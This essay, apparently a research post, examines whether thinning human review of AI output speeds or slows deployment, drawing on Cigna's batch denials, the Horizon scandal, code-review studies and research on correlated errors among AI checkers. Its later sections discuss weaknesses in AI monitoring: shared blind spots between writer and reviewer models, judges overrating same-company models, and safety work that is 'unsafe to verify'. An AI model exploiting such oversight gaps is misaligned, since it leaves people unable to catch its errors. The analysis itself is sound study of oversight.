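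At least one equation supports Clark's complaint. To show that rivalry between two countries leads both to neglect safety, the paper defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's. Safety affects security in that definition only by reducing capability. A country would therefore neglect safety just as much without a rival (ψ = 0), so the equation doesn't show that rivalry causes the neglect. The main claims about verification don't depend on this equation.

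Farsight's interviewer also objected that the paper relies on the logic of tech work and may not apply to other fields. Catalini replied that software is special because it has the fastest feedback and the most automated tests, and that the same forces will reach law, finance and medicine later. But by the paper's own formula, fast feedback makes software one of the easiest kinds of work to verify. The runaway risk zone should therefore be largest in slower fields, which makes the coding tools that dominate today's evidence on AI a weak test of it.

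The paper cites three precedents: the Flash Crash of 2010, the failure of Zillow's algorithmic home-buying business in 2021 and the collapse of the Texas power grid the same year. None fits the hastening argument well. The Flash Crash took minutes, so nothing stayed hidden for long. Zillow had bought the overpriced houses itself, and it closed the business when the losses became clear, as the delay argument would predict. The Texas failure had more to do with how the market priced resilience than with anyone approving a machine's output.

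Cigna's claim denials and the UK Post Office's accounting system are closer matches. Both used conventional software instead of modern AI, and in both the errors harmed people outside the organisation. Both are also scandals, and a company that notices its reviewers have failed and quietly holds back doesn't make the news, so these cases can show how the mechanism works but not how common it is.

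### Cigna's batch denials

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes how Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, handled this step. A program called PxDx checked whether the diagnosis in a claim was on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for the test or procedure. If it wasn't, the claim went to a doctor, who could reject a batch of such claims without opening the patients' files.

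Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, which is more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. The law still required a human reviewer, but this hardly limited how many claims the program could process.

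Patients had to pay for care that Cigna refused to cover, and one owed $350 for a vitamin D test. They soon learned that their claims had been denied, but they couldn't know that the doctor hadn't read them. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal, according to its internal documents. If patients appealed wrong denials no more often than correct ones, about 19 out of 20 errors went unchallenged. Cigna had developed the system more than a decade before the investigation, so the practice stayed out of public view for years.

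It is unclear how many of the denials were wrong. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that helped pay claims faster and didn't deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment. A program that matches codes correctly could reject many claims that Cigna had no duty to pay.

The case shows that a nominal sign-off can survive in healthcare, where Catalini and colleagues expect careful checking to last. It may be an extreme example, because an insurer gains when it wrongly rejects a claim and nobody appeals. In the cost model, L would be negative, so the company would have reason to prefer a careless reviewer even if a careful one cost nothing. Most companies lose something when their AI makes a mistake. The sign-off also carried legal risk, since patients sued Cigna within months of the investigation.

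### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999, the UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by a subsidiary of Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran most of the branches as independent businesses, had to cover any shortfalls in their accounts. Bugs made Horizon report shortfalls that didn't exist. Many subpostmasters paid these from their savings, and between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people based on Horizon data, often for theft or false accounting. The Post Office itself brought most of these prosecutions.

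The courts should have been the last check on the system's output, but Parliament had just weakened that check. In 1999 it repealed a rule that required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Courts then presumed that a computer was reliable unless the defence produced evidence that it wasn't, and subpostmasters had little access to the technical records that could have provided that evidence.

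The magazine *Computer Weekly* published several subpostmasters' accounts in 2009. An authoritative finding came in 2019, about 20 years after Horizon was first installed, when the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs could cause false shortfalls and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust".

These errors were only partly hidden. Subpostmasters could see a false shortfall as soon as their accounts failed to balance, and many complained. The public inquiry concluded in the first volume of its final report (2025) that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained that the system's data was accurate. A high detection rate does not delay deployment when the people who find the errors cannot stop it and those who can stop it lose nothing by continuing.

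The subpostmasters lost money, businesses and in some cases their freedom. The inquiry found that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result. Taxpayers bore much of the financial cost because the government funded the compensation, which had passed £1 billion by 2025. Despite its size, this cost did little to restrain the original decision because it came two decades later and somebody else paid it.

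Horizon passed its use milestone early. Well over ten thousand branches depended on it within a few years, and the Post Office was still using a later version in 2025. It is hard to say how much sooner this happened because of weak checks. The High Court considered the version introduced in 2017 far more robust than the original, so waiting for that level of reliability could have delayed the system by 17 years. But a Post Office that had to prove its accounts were right before collecting a shortfall would have had a strong reason to fix the bugs much sooner.

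## What organisations did when AI output outran their reviewers

Software offers the clearest evidence of what organisations do when AI produces more than people can check, because code platforms log every proposed change, who commented on it and who approved it. A developer or an AI agent proposes a change by submitting new code in a "pull request". Colleagues read the code and ask for corrections, and then somebody merges it into the product.

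*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double the number of merged code changes per engineer within a year. The company did not cap their spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

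### How much of the growth came from AI

He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI, because early users were already more productive and comparing them directly with non-users would have been misleading. They then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If everybody had responded to the target by splitting their work into 10% more changes, for example, the subtraction would have removed that 10%. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because developers started in different months.

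A developer's output rose by about 12% at the start and kept rising with use. The preferred estimate is that, at the usage levels of April 2026, output was 1.46 times what it would have been without AI. The raw average more than doubled, from 21.2 changes a month per active developer to 44.3, but that increase includes the effect of anything else that raised everyone's output. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that builds up over time. That is plausible, but the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

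The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so the extra changes weren't just old work cut into smaller pieces. Developers were active on only about one more day a month. None of these checks show whether the extra code was worth having.

None of this uncertainty affects a use milestone such as "AI writes half of all code changes". The share of changes that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%, so the company passed that milestone regardless of who read the changes.

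### Where the reviewing went

The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of developers who reviewed them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that got a human review with at least one written comment, which He and colleagues call substantive, fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that someone approved without comment stayed at roughly half.

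People did more substantive reviewing than before, which these percentages don't show. The table applies the percentages to a company that starts with 100 changes and ends with 310.

| What people did with the change | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7-fold |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9-fold |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 | 9-fold |

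Substantive reviews grew slightly faster than the number of reviewers. Consistent with this, the study also found that the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention, which the company spread over three times as much code.

How much this matters depends on how many flaws silent approvals caught. In the cost model, careful review catches 90% of flawed changes and rubber-stamping catches 20%. If those rates hold for reviews with comments and silent approvals, people would have caught 45% of the flaws before and 28% after. Flaws per merged change would rise by only about 30%, because half of the old reviews probably caught few flaws either. With three times as many changes, the total number of flaws would quadruple.

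To keep the old quality per change, the company would have needed its AI to make about a quarter fewer errors, which takes a little over two months if errors halve every six months. A reviewer can also approve a good change silently after reading it carefully, and in that case the company lost more.

### Why a flat revert rate doesn't settle quality

Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, stayed at about the same share of all changes or fell slightly. This is somewhat reassuring, because developers would have had to undo a lot more code if the company had started merging changes that broke the product within hours. The share of changes that developers merged also held up fairly well, slipping from 91% to 85%.

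However, people revert a flawed change only if they notice the flaw. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes are flawed. Good review lets ten of them through, and colleagues who know the code find five of those and revert them. Bad review lets 50 through, but because fewer people have read the code, they again find and revert only five. The revert rate is 0.5% in both cases, but five flaws remain in the first and 45 in the second. The company with the lawyer had the same problem when it took the fall in her corrections as good news.

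If reverts stayed a constant share of changes, the company had about three times as many of them, because it made 3.1 times as many changes. He and colleagues also report that AI-labelled changes were less likely to be reverts, but a revert is a change that undoes earlier work, so this doesn't show how often AI-labelled changes were themselves undone.

Developers can also fix a flaw without reverting the change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, but it is unclear from the data whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI code. To test this, He and colleagues tracked what developers did in the one or two weeks after merging an AI-labelled change. They opened more bug fixes in the same repository than after other changes, but the number of new features rose by about as much. The developers were busier in general, and there was no sign that they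 spent a larger share of their time on repairs.

This is probably the study's best evidence that quality held up, but it only covers repairs by the same person within two weeks. It excludes security holes that nobody exploits until the following year and working code that nobody will be able to modify. The label may also have gone mostly to safer changes.

Reverts may also have stayed flat because newer models made fewer errors, or because automated reviewers caught what people no longer did. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of five coding agents in real projects, found that several measures of quality and later maintenance vary more among agents than between agents and people. One company's revert rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate at another company, which may use a different agent.

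### A queue that did slow things down

Review slowed the company's work for part of 2025. The slowest tenth of changes took increasingly long to go from first draft to merge, eventually needing at least about 66 hours. Among changes that received a written comment from a person, that minimum for the slowest tenth rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026.

The company then began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval instead, so fewer joined the slow queue and the overall delay shrank. Even at its worst, the queue added about two days to the slowest changes with comments, which is negligible on the timescale of a forecast for transformative AI.

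A firm rule would have caused a much longer delay. Suppose the company had required a written human comment on 39% of changes, the earlier rate. Of the 310 changes in the table, 121 would have needed one, but reviewers commented on only 65. If those are monthly figures, the backlog would have grown by 56 changes a month, and after a year it would have taken more than ten months to clear. Long before then, developers would presumably have cut back their submissions. Reviewers could have kept up with only 167 changes (65/0.39), so output would have grown 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold.

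The delay reading predicts that gap for a company that keeps its standards. This company had a target for merged changes but none for review, so it relaxed its standards. It is only one company, and an unusually enthusiastic one. A bank or medical device maker might well have let the queue grow instead.

He and colleagues compared AI-labelled changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merge and drew about 9% more comments. They were just as likely to get a human review, so the decline in human review affected all code, whether or not it was labelled as AI work. The extra time wasn't necessarily spent reading, because a change can also sit untouched over a weekend. Still, if reviewers had trusted the AI blindly, AI-labelled changes should have gone through faster.

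### Comments per line in open-source AI projects

Human review also thinned in public projects that build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed more than 2,000 code repositories from 224 organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. By the end of that period, 17% of changes had traces of AI use. This is a minimum for the share of changes made with AI, because many developers leave no trace.

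About 80% of changes without traces of AI got a formal review from another person throughout. But the number of human comments per thousand lines on these changes fell to 46% of its early-2024 level, a decline that tracking only the share of changes reviewed would have missed. For changes with traces of AI, the number fell to 36% of the same baseline.

The total number of comments may not have fallen. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024, or 2.8 times as much. Each line received 46% as many comments, which implies about 1.3 times as many comments in total. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with a pooled average, but it is consistent with the behaviour of the company's reviewers, who commented as often as before while the amount of code grew.

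Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk. Each had at least 300 changes merged in at least one quarter. The share of their changes that a human reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% when counting only projects that were active the whole time. Bodkin and colleagues have a reason to stress this decline, because they want AI companies to let auditors question staff about the work they approve, but they call their evidence only suggestive.

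Fewer comments per line could also mean there is less to complain about. AI tends to write longer code, and automated tools now catch many small errors that people used to point out. A few comments about design can also be more useful than many about spelling. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the question, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed.

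But the developers also reported a heavier burden, which led some to review superficially or skip reviews. Those who used AI to help them review had at least as much difficulty keeping up as those who didn't. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

### Who counts as a reviewer

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-assisted and ordinary changes in the same open-source projects. Of the merged changes that people had made with an AI agent, 79% got no comment or review from anyone else, compared with about 20% of those made without one.

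Contributors who had written none of a project's existing code got the least scrutiny when they used AI. About 87% of their merged changes went in without feedback, after an average of about four hours. Without AI, such outsiders waited almost four days. Using AI seems unlikely to make a project trust strangers more, so the difference probably has another cause. Gao and colleagues suggest that these changes were mostly easy ones, but they didn't check. They also didn't link different usernames belonging to the same person, so some "outsiders" may have been regular members of the project.

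By contrast, people commented on or reviewed more than 98% of the merged changes that agents submitted from their own accounts. That count includes reviews by the developer who gave the agent the task, whereas a developer who submits the same code personally isn't counted as having reviewed it. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a human name on a change makes others less careful.

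In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that 40.1% of agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, while 21.5% of human-written changes had no reviewer other than their author. Agent-written changes therefore get more independent review than human-written ones if the invoking developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. In the contract example, the question is whether a lawyer who signs a draft she ordered from the model reviews it as independently as she would a colleague's draft.

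Their data also contain the best evidence that review can recover. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written changes had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written changes, which had held steady at about 14%. Developers may have merged agents' work unread while it was new to them, then started treating it like anyone else's. But Agarwal and colleagues note that another study found individual reviewers approving more and commenting less over time. The two findings could both be true, since a project can require a review of every change while its reviewers come to approve changes out of habit.

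It is unclear whether coverage is falling in open source as a whole. The decline in written comments is better supported, because both He et al. and Bodkin et al. found it, in different places with different methods.

### Fields where somebody has to sign

The cases already described suggest that the rules determine how review gets worse. No rule required the software company to have a person review every change, so it let the share reviewed fall. ICLR, the machine-learning conference, promises authors several reviews. It kept the number at about four per paper as submissions grew, but the reviews got shorter. Cigna needed a doctor to decide every medical denial, and its doctors still did so, but they spent 1.2 seconds on each.

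Neither case directly tests how people review a modern AI's work. The trial in Pakistan came closer, but its physicians had no patients waiting, so we can't tell from it what a hospital would do if its AI produced three times as many recommendations as its physicians could read.

If the pattern holds, bad review will be easiest to overlook in regulated work, because a company's records usually don't reveal rushed approvals, though they do show a drop in the share of work reviewed.

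### From code written to software used

Merged changes still have to be released to users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra coding reaches them. For more than 100,000 developers, they combined public activity on GitHub, the largest code platform, with Microsoft's records of which AI tools each developer used. They matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many developers who now appear not to use AI use it privately.

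The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What one counts | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A milestone based on measured output, such as "software output doubles", has therefore already been reached or is still far off, depending on which row of the table is used. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps became more common from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release didn't increase in any of the four. A growing share of new apps found hardly any users. The data don't show whether these apps are bad or people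 need more time to find them.

The proposed explanation is that human work later in the process limits output. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so at 0.25 extra code is of little use without extra human effort.

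In a simplified version with one human stage and equal weights, the formula is:

output = (0.5 × x^−3 + 0.5 × h^−3)^(−1/3)

Here x is the growth in code and h is the growth in what the human stage can handle. The exponent of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If code grows 2.8-fold and the human stage's capacity doesn't change (h = 1), output grows 1.24-fold. Even with unlimited code, output grows only 1.26-fold, so better coding agents would add almost nothing.

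If reviewers are the human stage and they start going through changes twice as fast, then h = 2 and output grows 2.27-fold. The formula contains no term for quality, so the result is the same whether they got better at reviewing or stopped reading. As with Amdahl's law, a human bottleneck delays measured output only as long as people don't speed up.

But review is only one possible bottleneck. Companies also have to decide what to build, test it with customers and launch it, and the estimates don't separate these tasks. Counting releases may also understate the gain, since a team that releases monthly can put twice as much into each version. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, and He and colleagues had no release records, so it is unknown how much of that company's tripled volume reached its customers.

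Usage figures are a better measure of realised gain than release counts. An app that nobody opens counts as a release, and may count as a sale, but it benefits no one. It also does little damage when it fails. Unread code is more worrying in products with many users, which is where the company in He's study was adding it.

### Agents spread, profits don't

McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026 found a similar gap across whole companies (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, the share using AI agents beyond the pilot stage rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller companies it stayed at 22%. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before.

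That 37% counts companies with any gain, however small, so it would stay flat if the same companies went from a tiny gain to a large one. But the share of respondents who called AI's impact significant and credited it with at least 5% of profit was also flat, at about 6%, which is some evidence against such a shift. All of these figures are respondents' own estimates, and few employees can really know what AI did to their company's profit.

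The spread of agents brings use milestones closer, at least in large companies. It is harder to tell whether flat profits are evidence of delay, because the survey doesn't measure how well people review AI work and there are other explanations. About a fifth of respondents said the running costs of AI had limited their use of it. McKinsey, which sells help with redesigning work around AI, thinks most companies haven't done so. And if every company in an industry gets the same savings, competition can force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits flat.

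Measured output can also miss gains. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. If a company replaces a tool that cost $50,000 a year with its own version, the seller's revenue falls by that amount. If the replacement works, a revenue milestone takes longer to reach even though the company has the same software for less money. If nobody reviewed the code properly, the saving may disappear later, and the company no longer has a supplier to call.

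Profit is closer to realised gain than revenue is, because it subtracts the cost of errors that a company has discovered and paid for. It doesn't subtract the cost of errors that haven't surfaced yet or that customers paid for, so a year of flat or rising profits can't show whether hidden errors are building up.

The survey also suggests why senior managers might be slow to notice bad review. The people who set targets like the one at He's company see less of the backlog of unread changes than the people who have to approve those changes. Among middle managers and staff without managerial duties, 47% reported at least one negative effect of AI on their work, from a list that included being overwhelmed by the volume of its output, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers.

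## AI as the checker, and the milestone of automated AI research

Both readings assume that people check AI's work. If AI checks it instead, volume matters much less, because a company that can afford a thousand extra drafts can usually afford a thousand extra checks. An AI reviewer also doesn't get tired and start skimming. At the software company that tripled its code changes, AI ended up reviewing 84% of them. The quality of the review then depends on whether the AI reviewer notices the kinds of mistakes that the AI writer makes.

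### Two checkers with shared blind spots

Suppose the company replaces its lawyer with two AI checkers, each of which misses 30% of the bad clauses. If their misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the bad clauses get past both. If they miss exactly the same clauses, the second checker adds nothing and 30% get through. The general formula is:

share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share that each checker misses on its own, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

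The table compares the AI checkers with the careful lawyer. The last column uses the cost model for a company that bears the whole loss from uncaught errors, with each AI check costing 1.

| Who checks | Bad clauses missed | p needed for 98% correct clauses | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lawyer | 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Two AI checkers, ρ = 0 | 9% | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Two AI checkers, ρ = 0.56 | 21% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
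| Two AI checkers, ρ = 1 | 30% | 0.93 | 0.74 |

Even two identical AI checkers lower the break-even reliability, because two AI checks cost 2 and the lawyer costs 60. If customers insist that 98% of clauses are right and errors halve every six months, a company using this pair has to wait about six months longer for a good enough model than it would with a careful lawyer, but about a year less than with a lawyer who rubber-stamps.

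A company that wrongly assumes independence would start using AI at p = 0.47. With a true correlation of 0.56, its average clause would then cost about 156 instead of 100. False alarms matter less. If the checkers wrongly flag one good clause in ten and a lawyer rewrites it, the break-even reliability rises only from 0.67 to 0.69.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The figure of 0.56 comes from an experiment in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which response was better in each of 400 pairs, and each model was right about 92% of the time. Two independent judges with that accuracy would both be wrong on about 0.6% of pairs, but these models erred together 7.7 times as often. Using leading models from different companies didn't help much, since they shared errors about as often as three Google models did.

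Some of this correlation may come from errors in the benchmark's answer key, because every accurate judge will seem to make the same mistake on a mislabelled pair. Hossain and colleagues found that added labelling errors made little difference for a group of weaker judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of pairs, so a few bad labels would matter less for them than for judges that are wrong on 8%.

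More judges add surprisingly little when errors are correlated. The number of independent judges that a panel of n is worth is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

At ρ = 0.56, three judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/0.56 = 1.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar limit for a different set of models, where nine judges were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent ones.

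Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On questions about Colombian law, models that failed picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of those questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a company that doesn't know the answer can't tell which model is right.

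This matters most when the checker resembles the writer. Suppose a checker answers each question itself and rejects any answer that differs from its own. If it also gets half of the writer's failed questions wrong, and its wrong answer matches the writer's on 60% of those, it misses 30% of the writer's errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family have correlated errors by construction, unless the reviewer has a separate statement of what the work should do.

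Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. AI reviewers may therefore miss rare errors too, because the errors that remain are the ones that all good models make. Human reviewers miss rare errors partly because they have stopped expecting any.

Still, a different model does catch some errors that the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that had written the material found 56 errors, and a second review by the same model raised the total to 64. When a model from another company did the second review instead, the total reached 85. Two independent reviews would have found about 96, so the lower total implies a correlation of roughly 0.3. However, Song used one of the better runs for the mixed pair, and two reviews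 by the outside model did nearly as well, so the gain may come more from the outside model being a stronger reviewer than from its being a different one.

AI reviewers can also break good work, which the detection formula ignores. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could rewrite the solution but couldn't run it. The table shows the share of final solutions that passed the tests.

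| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's 10 failed solutions but broke 13 of the 106 that worked. If b is the share of good work that a reviewer breaks, review improves the output only while:

p < d / (d + b)

Claude's review fixed 79% of GPT-5.5's failed solutions and broke 6% of its working ones. At those rates, review would break more solutions than it fixed once more than about 93% of them already worked. A company can avoid most of this harm by running tests before it accepts a reviewer's changes.

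### How many bugs AI reviewers catch

The best AI code reviewers now find most of the bugs that people eventually find. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, traced known bugs to the code changes that introduced them, then gave AI reviewers those changes without saying that they contained a bug. On public projects, the best reviewer in July 2026 identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for a February model. The share of bugs missed nearly halved in those five months.

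It also caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had found only after merging the change. Human reviewers had missed these bugs, so an AI reviewer seems able to add a lot to human review.

However, a benchmark built from known bugs leaves out any that nobody has found. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on a large company's private code, where reviewers more often needed to know the rest of the project. The changes also date back as far as 2015, so people wrote many of them. An AI reviewer may do worse on code from a model with the same blind spots. The scores also don't count false alarms, and Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *CR-Bench* that reviewers designed to identify every hidden issue can report many spurious ones.

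False alarms take up the attention of any human reviewer who remains. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues but no more serious ones, and saved them no time.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives a lower figure from real use. The company ran its automated reviewer over old code changes and estimated that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. If future bugs are similar, a third fewer would reach users, which equals about three and a half months of progress when errors halve every six months. Anthropic made this estimate for its own product, and it doesn't account for the burden of false alarms. Bugs that cause incidents may be unusually hard to spot.

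### Tasks that are easy to check

Shared blind spots matter little when a program can test the answer. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, claims that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train for:

- People agree on what a good answer is.
- Checking an answer takes seconds.
- A computer can check many answers at once.
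- The check closely tracks quality.
- The check can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them.

The mechanism is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from their scores. A reliable automatic check supplies those scores, so p rises quickly. The check also catches errors once the model is in use, which keeps d high however inattentive people are. Neither reading applies much to such work, because nobody has to wait for a human reviewer and few errors stay hidden.

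Other tasks are harder to check than to do, and Wei gives the example of an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks that are easy to check. That is weak support for a law, since he also says that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check, which leaves few others to compare them with. Karpathy makes the same claim and gives a similar explanation, that AI has to improve at tasks without a check through generalisation or imitation.

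In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of four. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress.

Greenblatt's explanation is that AI can write its own tests and keep improving its work until it passes them, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result. He thinks the horizon for 90% success is much shorter, perhaps hours or days. But a company can try again when a failure is obvious, so it can use AI at a success rate that would be unacceptable for contracts.

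Part of his evidence comes from his own experiments. On two software projects that might take a person 3 to 30 years, AI did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. He doesn't name the projects, so others can't check this. On a research task where progress was hard, AI did between a few days' and just over a week's worth of useful work.

These results led Greenblatt to nearly double his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%, though he calls his guesses unstable. He thinks little AI research is currently of the easy kind, so his forecast also depends on AI making progress elsewhere.

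### Tasks that are hard to check

People often speak of "hard-to-check" tasks as one group, but they can be hard for quite different reasons.

| Why checking is hard | Example | Would better AI checkers help? |
|---|---|---|
| The result takes years | Whether a new diet keeps people healthy | Only a little |
| A test costs a lot | Whether a training method works at full scale | Partly, by choosing what to test |
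| The goal is unclear or needs judgement | Whether a research question is worth pursuing | Yes, if their judgement is good |
| A failed test could do serious harm | Whether a very powerful AI is safe to release | Only if they can judge without the test |
| People can't follow the argument | Whether a proof of such an AI's safety is sound | Only if people can trust the checker |

Expensive tests are probably the easiest of these problems to solve with money. The hardest problems are in safety research, where some tasks are "unsafe to verify", according to *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Researchers can find out whether a model is more capable by trying it, but they can't safely find out whether a dangerous model is trustworthy that way.

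Some people conclude from the gap that transformative AI is further off than benchmarks suggest. Models improve fastest where developers can score their attempts, and nobody can quickly score research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. This weakness doesn't show up in benchmarks because they leave out such work. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that every existing evaluation contains too few "fuzzy" tasks, whose goals are unclear or whose results are hard to judge. Epoch AI, a research organisation, warns of "streetlighting", or extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure, and has listed the tasks in AI research to show what the benchmarks miss.

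The gap seems real. Greenblatt thinks AI's judgement is improving much more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. He estimates that horizons on typical internal tasks at AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and so 40 to 60 times shorter than on the easy-to-check ones. That is nearly two years of progress if horizons double every four months.

But a gap in ability causes a delay only if the missing ability is needed. Greenblatt thinks that much progress in AI comes from fairly routine research, which fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed up a lot. People may also underestimate progress on hard-to-check work because they tend to judge it as either usable or not. If each new model writes a slightly better paper but none is good enough to publish, the models will seem not to have improved.

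### When the developer checks its own research

An AI company bears the losses from many of the errors in its own research. If a bug ruins a training run, the company loses the computing time and the weeks it took. In the cost model, a company that bears the whole loss and knows how good its review is should hold back when review gets worse. AI research should therefore fit the delay reading better than insurance claims do, at least for errors that make a model less capable. Errors that make a model less safe can also harm people outside the company, so the company may not bear the whole loss.

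Anthropic expects human review to matter more as Claude does more of the work. It says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter as in 2024. Anthropic admits that the increase in lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also warns that if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, human review will become the bottleneck in AI development. Under Amdahl's law, review limits the overall speed only as long as the company requires it.

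In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. This is a milestone in how AI is used, since people still supervise the work, and the figure doesn't measure how closely they check it. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. This calls for caution because Kim and colleagues found that AI judges tend to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company.

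Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Worse review would turn some of those successes into failures if the interventions corrected real mistakes, but it would make little difference if people mostly answered questions or supplied passwords.

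Two experiments show how much automated research depends on having a score. In the first, Anthropic had Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of a performance gap recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week, while the agents recovered 97% over 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and designed the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so even a good score can overstate the gain in practice.

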